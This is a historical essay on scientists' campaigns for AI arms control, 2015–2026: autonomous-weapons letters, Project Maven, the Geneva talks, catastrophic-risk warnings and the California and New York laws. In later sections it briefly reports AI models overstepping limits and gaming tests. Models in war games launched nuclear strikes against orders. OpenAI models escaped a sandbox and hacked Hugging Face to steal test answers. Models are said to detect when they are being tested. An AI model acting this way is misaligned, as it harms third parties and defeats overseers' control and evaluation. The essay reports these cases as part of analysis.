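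Some people think the loss is small. *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026) presents a century of such agreements as predictably bad for the United States, on the grounds that it keeps its promises while its rivals do not. The Krasnoyarsk radar supports her argument, because it violated the ABM Treaty. But the Soviet Union tore the radar down while the treaty was still in force and the two governments were talking to each other. Von Hippel and his co-authors acknowledge that the present governments in Washington, Moscow and Beijing have not welcomed ideas from independent scientists. They advise young physicists to build international networks anyway, and point out that few people in 1985 predicted what Gorbachev would do.

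## AI researchers against autonomous weapons and military contracts, from 2015

The AI campaign most like nuclear arms control concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. These include drones that search an area for people who fit a description and then kill them, but not drones that a pilot steers by radio.

### The open letter of 2015

On 28 July 2015 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Toby Walsh announced an open letter at an AI conference in Buenos Aires. Its signers called for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about dangerous technologies, had helped organise the letter.

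The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) mainly warns of an arms race. The signers thought that armies could deploy autonomous weapons within years, and that if one major power pressed ahead, the others would almost certainly follow. The weapons need no rare or expensive raw materials, so every significant military could mass-produce them. Some would then reach the black market, and terrorists and dictators could use them for assassinations or to kill members of a particular ethnic group. The signers accepted that replacing soldiers with machines could reduce the owner's casualties, but thought it would also make going to war easier.

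The low cost of autonomous weapons made a ban more urgent but also harder to enforce. The Acheson–Lilienthal plan of 1946 depended on control of uranium, which an international body could have owned, but an autonomous drone uses motors, cameras and chips that anybody can buy.

Tegmark's *Open letter on AI weapons* (2015) reports that more than 1,700 AI and robotics researchers signed the letter within days, including 14 current and past presidents of professional associations. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 3,037 researchers among the signers by January 2016. The signers whom newspapers mentioned first were mostly famous for work outside AI research. Rappler's *Hawking, Musk seek ban on weaponized artificial intelligence* named the physicist Stephen Hawking, the businessman Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, along with one leading AI researcher, Demis Hassabis,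 the head of Google DeepMind.

The letter came out shortly before the seventieth anniversary of Hiroshima. Asaro pointed out in *Ban Killer Robots before They Become Weapons of Mass Destruction* that Einstein and Bertrand Russell had made their appeal ten years after the bombing. The AI researchers gave their warning early, as Franck's committee had, but unlike the committee they could do so in public.

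They also claimed to speak for their profession, writing that most AI researchers had no interest in building weapons and did not want others to "tarnish their field" and provoke a public backlash against AI. This argument is partly self-interested. They compared themselves to the physicists who had supported the treaties against blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in space. Those examples flatter their case, because no army depended on either weapon when governments banned it. Physicists had much less success against weapons that armies already wanted.

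### Promises not to build them

In August 2017, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies from 26 countries urged the United Nations to act on autonomous weapons (Future of Life Institute, *Killer robots*, 2017). They said they felt "especially responsible in raising this alarm" because their companies were building the technology (Future of Life Institute, *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, 2017). Atomic scientists had claimed the same responsibility in 1945, though they had already built their weapon.

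The next year many of the same people signed the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018), promising not to develop, make, trade or use lethal autonomous weapons, or support anyone else who did. They gave a moral reason, that nobody should leave the decision to take a human life to a machine, and a practical one, that such weapons would be destabilising. They said they were making the promise because governments had not yet made any rules. When the Future of Life Institute (2018) announced the pledge in July, more than 160 companies and organisations and 2,400 individuals had signed, including Google DeepMind, Hassabis, Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the methods behind modern AI.

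The pledge resembles the physicists' boycott of Star Wars money, except that companies joined it. But nobody enforces it, and it covers only one kind of weapon, so a signer could still help an army find targets as long as a person gave the order to fire.

A boycott that same spring had a quicker result. In April 2018, about 50 researchers announced that they would stop working with the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology because one of its centres had a partnership with the arms company Hanwha Systems. Belfield reports that the institute soon said it would not work on autonomous weapons. It may not have given up much, since it is unclear whether the centre had planned to build any. Still, academics can put more pressure on a university than on an arms company or an army, because a university depends more on working with them.

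### Thirteen years of talks in Geneva

The international talks began before the letters. Activists launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in early 2013. Late that year, the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, agreed to consider autonomous weapons. Walsh told Communications of the ACM (2015) that he and his colleagues had submitted their letter to "help move the UN talks along".

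Talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons moved slowly. In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts, chaired by the Netherlands, to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty. By September 2025, 42 countries were ready to negotiate from the group's draft, and a year later more than 70 were, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). On 5 September 2026 the convention's 128 members agreed on a text defining the weapons (Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026).

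António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2026, and the last chance to start them was a five-day conference in November. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed negotiating a binding agreement. A clear majority supported the proposal, but the convention works by consensus, so any member can block a decision.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. By Thursday evening, delegates had put every important part of it in square brackets, which mark disputed text. During Friday night, the proposal's supporters gave up the word "protocol", which would have meant a treaty, and accepted the vaguer "instrument". At about two in the morning, the draft still said that states would "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly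 objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold works for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, so his view of Russian and American motives is not neutral, but news reports confirm the outcome.

The experts now have until the end of 2028 to develop an instrument, and states will decide only after that whether it should be binding. No treaty on autonomous weapons exists, and no government has formally begun negotiating one. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), the United States wanted voluntary norms, while Russia held that existing laws of war already cover such weapons. In September, Lex International had also named India and Israel as leading opponents of negotiations. The conference's Swiss president called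 the result a "significant step forward". Max Tegmark, the physicist and AI researcher who founded the Future of Life Institute, complained in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) that states had agreed "to just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

Belfield credits AI researchers with key roles in persuading arms control groups to take up the issue and in establishing the UN process. That seems right, but their influence went little further. The talks attracted a majority of countries but didn't change the positions of the ones that matter most. The three governments that signed the test ban in 1963 were doing most of the nuclear testing, and each had its own reasons to stop. In 2026, by contrast, the United States and Russia were developing autonomous weapons and wanted to do so without restrictions.

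The campaigners also had no evidence comparable to the strontium-90 found in children's teeth. Belfield noted in 2020 that nobody had figures on the harm autonomous weapons do to civilians, and that none would exist until armies used them. According to activists, armed drones that could strike without a human decision had appeared in a few conflicts by November 2026 but were not yet widespread. A disadvantage of warning early is that the evidence most likely to persuade governments arrives after they have become reluctant to give up the weapon.

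Løvold thinks that countries serious about a treaty must now pursue it outside the convention. Supporters of bans on landmines and cluster bombs gave up on the same forum and wrote their own treaties, which neither the United States nor Russia joined. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* suggests that many governments are sympathetic to a similar treaty on autonomous weapons. Such a treaty might make the weapons less respectable, but it would mainly bind countries that were not going to build many of them.

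### The protest over Project Maven

Google responded to some employees' objections to its military work while diplomats were still arguing over autonomous weapons. In April 2017 the US Department of Defense started Project Maven, which used machine learning to identify people and objects in drone footage. Google's part in it became public in March 2018. Within a month more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to The Washington Times (2018). The number of signatures later passed 4,000.

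The employees demanded that Google cancel its work on Maven, and that it adopt and enforce a policy that neither it nor its contractors would "ever build warfare technology". Their letter, quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*, gave both moral and business reasons. They wrote that Google could not "outsource the moral responsibility" for its technology, and that the contract would damage its brand and its ability to compete for talent. They expected the objection that Microsoft and Amazon were doing such work too, and answered that this made it no less risky for Google, whose motto was "Don't Be Evil" and whose products reached billions of people (Common Dreams, 2018).

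In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract and published a set of AI principles. In October it withdrew from bidding for a large Pentagon cloud-computing contract. The sociologist Casilli, who had signed an academics' letter in support of the employees, noted the limits of the principles in *An open letter to tell Google to commit to not weaponizing its technology* (2018). Google promised not to develop AI weapons but said it would go on working with the military.

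So the Google employees won most of their first demand and part of their second. Few scientists involved in nuclear arms control got so much so quickly, but the employees had asked for much less. They wanted Google to leave one project, which the Pentagon could continue without it.

### Why refusal worked in 2018

Google needed these employees more than it needed the contract. AI specialists were so scarce that people with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year, according to a newspaper report that Belfield cites. Hassabis had said that there "aren't enough researchers to go around" and that the best thing they could do was "vote with their feet". The employees could believably threaten to leave because a dozen other companies would have hired them.

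Google also sold to the public, which made it easier to embarrass than an arms manufacturer. The employees had to persuade only a few executives, not Congress or the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Those executives worked in the same buildings and had spent years telling them that the company was different.

Every success depended on somebody discovering the project and on thousands of people being willing to protest again. Some employees saw this weakness at the time. In August 2018 another secret project became known, a censored search engine for China, and staff organised again. Two of them wrote in an anonymous email that protesting against each new project in turn "amounts to unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole".

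### What became of Google's promise

Maven continued without Google. Palantir, one of the military contractors the letter-writers had not wanted Google to be associated with, became the main supplier of the project's software.

In February 2025 Google removed from its principles the promise not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Hassabis and another executive explained the new version in a company blog post, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments sharing their values should work together to support national security. Hassabis had signed both the 2015 letter and the 2018 pledge. Dropping the promise did not strictly break the pledge, which covers only lethal autonomous weapons. But the promise had been the Maven protest's most solid achievement, and it had lasted less than seven years. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200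 million each to Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's company xAI.

The next large dispute, in February 2026, was between the Pentagon and the management of Anthropic, which refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for any lawful purpose. President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a measure normally aimed at foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued the government. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter supporting Anthropic's two limits. Within hours of Trump's order, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon and said it contained similar protections.

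Anthropic's position differed from that of the 2018 pledge. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that fully autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence, but that today's models were too unreliable to control them. This objection relies more on expert authority than on moral authority, and it could stop applying as the models improve. Anthropic had also been selling to the military for some time, so it had something to withhold. A company that had refused all such work probably could not have provoked the same dispute.

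The advantages that the Google employees enjoyed in 2018 had mostly gone by then. There were several capable suppliers, so if one refused a contract, another could take it. Jobs were also less secure. Google cut about 12,000 jobs in early 2023, and in 2024 it dismissed around fifty people after sit-ins against a contract with the Israeli government. The best AI researchers could still demand very high pay, but most of the thousands who sign a staff letter could not. Company policy had changed too, as Russia's invasion of Ukraine and the rivalry with China made military work look more respectable than it had in 2018. Unlike the physicists who boycotted Star Wars, who had made a promise about their own work, the Google employees had relied on a policy that their managers could rewrite.

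### The case for working on verification

In June 2026, Fujimoto and Benz of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory proposed a different role for AI researchers. They want these researchers to take a leading part in arms control research on military AI, above all in finding ways to check that a country is keeping an agreement.

Their reason is that nuclear verification rests on physical measurements that experts from either side can repeat. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, for instance, banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. Inspectors told them apart by the pattern of neutrons coming from their warheads. Nobody has an equivalent instrument for AI. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks cannot yet produce evidence that all experts from friendly countries would accept, let alone experts from hostile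 ones.

Fujimoto and Benz add a difficulty that the nuclear negotiators never had. Unlike a warhead, an AI system makes decisions, so a government that relied on one might break an agreement without meaning to. They cite an experiment in which five language models played the leaders of rival countries. All five showed some tendency to escalate, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. In a later study of twelve newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders. These models are all out of date now, and a simulated war may be a poor guide to a real one. But the worry does not depend on the particular models, because a rival cannot inspect an AI system and be sure how it will behave in a crisis.

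They suggest that countries first agree on which parts of a system inspectors could see, such as its code, training data or logs, and that researchers find out whether limits on computing power would reduce the danger. They hypothesize that computing power tracks risk more closely in military systems than in general ones. This is possible for the planning and command systems that worry them most, but it looks doubtful for small autonomous weapons, since the 2015 letter's main point was that such weapons would be cheap. A drone that chooses its own targets may differ from a remotely piloted one only in its software, which its owner could change after the inspectors leave.

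Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge that private companies, not governments, are leading the development of AI, and that the technology may change faster than diplomats can negotiate. They concede that the time for AI arms control "may not be now" and that governments might begin with smaller steps to build confidence. They also discuss the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which still has no formal verification system because research is spread across many countries and companies and most of it also has peaceful uses. They expect military AI to be even harder to verify. They argue that these obstacles make the risks more urgent, which is true but does not make verification more feasible.

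The better argument for their proposal is historical. The seismologists who set up their instruments in Kazakhstan in 1986 took away Reagan officials' main excuse for opposing a test ban, though they could not make Reagan himself want one. Russia and the United States have not rested their case against an autonomous weapons treaty mainly on verification, so showing that one could be verified would embarrass them less. That work would still take years to prepare, and an opening for a treaty may not last long. Researchers who want to do it will also need to learn how armies use AI, which will be difficult for those who have promised to have nothing to do with armies.

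## Warnings about catastrophic AI risk, 2023 to August 2026

### Three warnings in one spring

By 2023 many AI researchers worried less about particular weapons than about where AI in general was heading. In March OpenAI released GPT-4, a much stronger language model than the one that had made its chatbot ChatGPT famous. Later that month the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months.

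*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, called for a public and verifiable pause by all the main developers, and for a government moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write safety rules for outsiders to audit. OpenAI had recently written that leading developers might at some point need to limit the growth of the computing power they used, and the signers replied that "that point is now." They also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power and liability for harm.

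More than 31,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Elon Musk, who had founded xAI that month. No major laboratory paused. Akhil (2023), in *Pause Giant AI Experiments!*, the institute's newsletter for March, called the Franck Report and Szilard's petition relevant today, but those appeals had also failed to change anyone's decision.

On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, 75, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, announced that he had left Google. According to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023), he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without "considering how this impacts Google", though he thought the company had acted very responsibly. He had once expected machines to become smarter than people in 30 to 50 years or more, but now expected it sooner. He told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his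 life's work. That month Bengio told the BBC that he felt "lost" over his own life's work.

Hinton sacrificed much less by leaving than Rotblat had, but his departure had far more effect at the time because newspapers around the world reported it. He gave up his job to speak freely. He was not refusing to work on AI, since he blamed neither his employer nor his colleagues. People listened to him because he seemed to have nothing to gain.

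The third warning came on 30 May in a single sentence from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit. It called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". More than 350 people signed, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023), including Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signers listed in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also include several professors from Chinese universities and a US congressman, Ted Lieu. No leader from Meta signed. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, said in its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) that people needed to have the conversations nuclear scientists had before they built the bomb.

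The organisers kept the 2023 statement short so that people who worried about the worst risks could say so without having to agree on anything else. This worked, but the signers agreed only that there was a problem, whereas the American experts behind the ABM Treaty had agreed on a policy. The 2023 signers did not ask any government for anything in particular, and the executives among them could go on training models.

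### What governments did next

In April, within weeks of the pause letter, a group of members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI Act responded to it. They wrote that they found some of the letter alarmist but shared its main concern. They asked for a world summit on AI but did not support a pause.

American senators discussed the pause on 16 May, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified before a Judiciary subcommittee. Richard Blumenthal, the chairman, said that the rest of the world would not wait. He also quoted Altman's earlier warning that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and suggested that Altman may have meant its effect on jobs. In July the subcommittee called Bengio, Russell and Dario Amodei of Anthropic to testify. The warnings had helped scientists get heard in Congress, but Congress passed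 no law on the risks they described.

The link between the warnings and British policy is better documented. The day after the extinction statement, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said his government was looking at the matter "very carefully", and a week later he announced a summit. On 26 October he quoted the statement in full in the speech announcing an AI Safety Institute to test new models. But Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had met Sunak on 24 May, before the statement came out, and the official account of the meeting already mentioned existential threats. Their access to him may have mattered as much as the public statement they signed.

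At the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union signed a declaration recognising that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They did not agree to any limits on AI.

President Biden's executive order on AI came two days before the summit. It required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to give the government the results of their safety tests. The connection with the scientists' warnings is mainly one of timing, since the order also covered discrimination, privacy and jobs, and Biden had many reasons to worry about AI by then. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that Biden had grown more concerned after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with a rogue AI as the villain. The United States announced a safety institute within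 days of the order, a few days after the British announcement.

On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Donald Trump revoked the order, as the Republicans had promised in their platform. Musk, who had signed the pause letter, was then one of his closest advisers. The focus of the summits changed too. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies had promised to publish plans for handling severe risks. The next, in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit, and Vice President Vance said there that he had come to talk about AI opportunity and not AI safety. In 2026 New Delhi hosted an AI Impact Summit. The two safety institutes remained open, but the British government replaced "Safety" in its institute's name with "Security", and the Americans renamed theirs the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

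The Trump administration started to control the most capable models in 2026, after learning what one of them could do. On 7 April Anthropic revealed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly twenty years. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), this prompted the administration to act as the industry's gatekeeper. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend two later models for several weeks and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of another. Officials who had thrown out Biden's reporting rule were now deciding who could use a model. They had heard scientists' warnings for more than a year, but open letters had little to do with the change.

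### California's two bills and New York's act

The scientists could test their influence more directly in the American states, where legislators were voting on rules for AI. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI, the most capable general models of the time. The bill would have required developers to write and follow safety plans, be able to shut a model down, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing a catastrophe.

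Hinton and Bengio campaigned for California's AI bill. In August 2024, they and two colleagues called it "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. They pointed out that developers would need no licence and would assess their own risks, and that the bill covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. They said dropping such basic measures would be a historic mistake, and complained that sandwich shops faced more regulation than AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. Employees of leading AI companies also backed the bill in a statement (Axios, *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill*, 2024), but OpenAI opposed it.

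The bill had many well-connected opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) and its allies told the governor, Gavin Newsom, that it demanded "unrealistic guarantees" and would make companies liable regardless of fault. In a letter from a second coalition, NetChoice (2024) objected that the bill regulated the development of models instead of their misuse. Meta and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed it. House Science Committee Democrats (2024) still found substantial problems with the bill after the legislature weakened it. Researchers were also divided. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist as eminent as most of the bill's supporters, published an article against it, and Bengio (2024) answered her in *Fortune*.

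The legislature passed the bill easily. While Newsom was deciding whether to sign it, he said in an interview that the decision on such a bill depended on "who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were (quoted in the Los Angeles Times, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, 2024). He vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models would give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

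SB 1047's focus on the largest models cannot have been Governor Newsom's whole reason for vetoing it, because exactly a year later he signed a law that also covers only the largest models. In between, he asked a group of experts for advice and chose Li as one of its three leaders. *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53* (Lima-Strong, 2025) describes how Wiener wrote a new bill, SB 53, and changed it to match the group's report. *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (California Governor's Office, 2025) also presents the law as a response to the report. The documented path from scientists to the statute therefore ran through experts the governor had picked, including Li, who was less famous than Hinton and Bengio but had more access.

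The companies also found SB 53 easier to accept. Anthropic endorsed it, while Meta and OpenAI spoke favorably of it but did not campaign for it. Some industry trade groups still asked for a veto.

New York went through a similar process in a few months. Its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, in a form close to SB 1047. In December Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text with SB 53's, almost word for word, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill* (2025). The sponsors, Andrew Gounardes and Alex Bores, negotiated to restore some of the original text, and Gounardes accused technology and venture capital firms of trying to "literally write their own AI safety laws for us" (City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025)). Hochul signed the original act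 that month on condition that the legislature amend it. She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. The law firm Cooley compares the New York texts with California's law in *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, original | RAISE Act, amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Over $100 million spent training one model | Over $500 million yearly revenue | Over $100 million spent on computing in total | Over $500 million yearly revenue |
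| Ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Usual deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Highest fine | 10 per cent of the model's computing cost, then 30 | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Its own whistleblower protections | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

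Developers in both states must publish their safety plans and report on new models, but neither state's law forbids them to release a dangerous model. Both laws fall below the minimum set out in Bengio and Hinton's letter, but they are the most concrete result of the warnings up to August 2026. The bill Newsom vetoed probably helped California's later law pass. He had accepted the need for regulation in his veto message, which made it awkward for him to refuse a milder bill.

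### The critics

Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio, and was Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025. He called the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence "preposterously ridiculous". In his view, language models lack a basic understanding of the physical world and cannot really plan, so nobody yet knows what a superhuman system would look like or how to regulate it. He also argued that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that people wrongly project their own onto machines. He thought engineers could make AI safe by steady improvement, as they did with jet engines.

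Events have weakened the first part of his argument. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. This took a good deal of planning. The second part holds up better, because the models were trying to raise a test score and showed no sign of seeking power. But they still did harm, and Hinton and Bengio's worry never depended on machines enjoying power over people. The two sides mainly disagree about whether ordinary engineering can fix such behaviour quickly enough.

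Other critics thought that talk of extinction distracted from harm that AI was already doing. The pause letter's first footnote cited a paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. The four objected publicly within days. They wrote that the letter focused on imaginary future minds and ignored the exploitation of workers, the taking of people's data and the concentration of power in a few companies. They also thought that predictions of doom made the companies' products sound more powerful than they were.

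Hendrycks replied that governments had to deal with present and future harms together, and compared AI with pandemics, which hardly anyone had prepared for before COVID-19. California's record supports him. In the month before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks of AI, so if either concern crowded out the other there, the known risks crowded out the catastrophic ones. Experiments on public opinion have not found much crowding out either. The critics' complaint fits the Bletchley summit better, since its organisers concentrated on frontier models and paid less attention to everyday harms.

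LeCun also accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of using fear to get rules that would shut out smaller competitors and open-source developers. This accusation does not fit well with OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, a bill that put its burdens on the richest developers. But that opposition leaves Altman open to a different criticism, since he had signed a statement ranking AI with nuclear war before his company fought the first serious American bill on the subject.

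### Reports and talks with China

Bengio had more success chairing a committee than campaigning. The governments at Bletchley commissioned a review of the evidence on AI risks and put him in charge. The first full *International AI Safety Report* appeared in January 2025, written by 96 experts with an advisory panel nominated by 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. It makes no policy recommendations and describes where experts disagree, including over how likely people are to lose control of AI. This restraint is probably why so many governments find the report acceptable, but it leaves readers to decide what to do. The United States supported the first edition but declined to support the second, which appeared in February 2026.

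The United Nations General Assembly created its own Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, with forty members who serve in a personal capacity. It too is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it. The General Assembly approved the members in February 2026, with the United States, the leading AI power, voting against. The panel fits Haas's idea of experts who gain influence by holding posts in international bodies, but American opposition puts it at a disadvantage from the start.

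The closest thing to Pugwash is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began at an English country house in October 2023. Bengio and Russell have taken part from the start, along with Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner who teaches at Tsinghua University in Beijing. At the March 2024 meeting in Beijing, the participants recalled that scientists and governments had worked together in the Cold War to avert a nuclear catastrophe. They proposed "red lines", including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Later meetings took place in Venice and Shanghai. The participants publish a joint statement each time, whereas those at Pugwash came to prefer confidential talks. Outsiders can quote the statements, but publishing them presumably limits what Chinese scientists can agree to.

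The order of events is at most weak evidence that the dialogues influenced the American and Chinese governments. Officials from the two countries held formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but Biden and Xi Jinping had arranged those talks in November 2023, before the Beijing meeting. In November 2024 the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but this was not one of the scientists' red lines.

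### From superintelligence to the Vatican

In September 2025 more than 200 public figures, including Nobel laureates and AI scientists, asked the United Nations for binding international limits on AI by the end of 2026. The Hans India's *World Leaders and AI Pioneers Urge UN to Establish Binding Global AI* reports that Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize winner, presented the appeal in New York. A month later the Future of Life Institute went further by calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at nearly all mental work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that people could build it safely and the public strongly supported building it. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and the Duke of Sussex, but the heads of the leading AI companies did not. By the summer of 2026 the statement had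 about 134,000 signatures, and no government had adopted such a ban.

From 14 to 16 July 2026, more than 200 people met at the papal estate at Castel Gandolfo and in Rome to discuss AI and nuclear war. Thirty of them were Nobel laureates or laureate organisations, according to Aleteia's *Nobel laureates call for end of AI-assisted nuclear arms race* (2026). Experts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also attended, according to Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026). Pugwash helped organise the meeting, according to its *Global Nobel Laureates Assembly on Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear War* (2026), and its secretary general, Karen Hallberg, compared the moment there with the start of the nuclear age.

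The Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) calls for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into the systems that control nuclear weapons. It says AI should not be allowed to improve itself fully automatically without the means to monitor and halt it, and asks governments and companies to make a coordinated slowdown possible. It ends with the Russell–Einstein Manifesto's appeal to people to remember their humanity and forget the rest. The physicist and laureate David Gross admitted that people had heard the suggestions before (Independent Catholic News' *Nobel Laureates sign Rome Declaration on Nuclear Weapons and AI*).

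In *AI for peace*, Diaz-Maurin (2026) counts over a dozen laureates among the declaration's signers. Like Russell's signers in 1955, they had great prestige, but most of it came from other fields. Nikita Gryazin of the European Leadership Network, quoted by Clarke, called the declaration a useful starting point whose value would depend on governments turning it into rules. No government had done so by the end of August 2026.

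In June, Anthropic called for a way to pause AI development worldwide, after disclosing that its Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of its code. A week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. They warned that AI might soon design its own successors faster than anyone could understand or control, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing such work. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford, a policy specialist who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause.

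In 2023 the Future of Life Institute had asked the companies to stop. Now many of the companies' leaders were saying that they could not stop alone, because a company that slowed down would lose to its rivals. Their motives are hard to judge, because a rule that bound everyone would suit both a conscientious company and one that wanted to look responsible while it carried on. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape the wording and that he had discussed pacing with White House officials, so the statement was partly a product of the companies it was supposed to restrain. Some signers used stronger language than the statement contained. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared what was coming to a runaway nuclear chain reaction.

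The statement quickly won some political support. Congressman Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, endorsed it on 4 August and called for mandatory rules, citing the break-in and the warnings of "the people building" AI systems (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). Any government that wanted to slow AI down would also have to consider investors, since Axios estimated that roughly 40 per cent of the stock market was tied to the expectation that AI would keep advancing.

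## Resignations, warnings and the government response, September to December 2026

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic, announced on the social network X that he was leaving the company and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

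*An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was too weak for the pressure they were under, but did not call it fake. Their researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He thought Anthropic was racing because it believed it was the only responsible laboratory, according to *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’* (Chivers, 2026). Many physicists had joined the Manhattan Project out of a similar fear of Germany. Rotblat left when the German bomb turned out not to exist, whereas Coxon left even though Anthropic's competitors were real.

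In an interview the next day, he said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would happen later, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He added that models now routinely detect when someone is testing them, which makes the tests a poorer guide to how they behave at other times.

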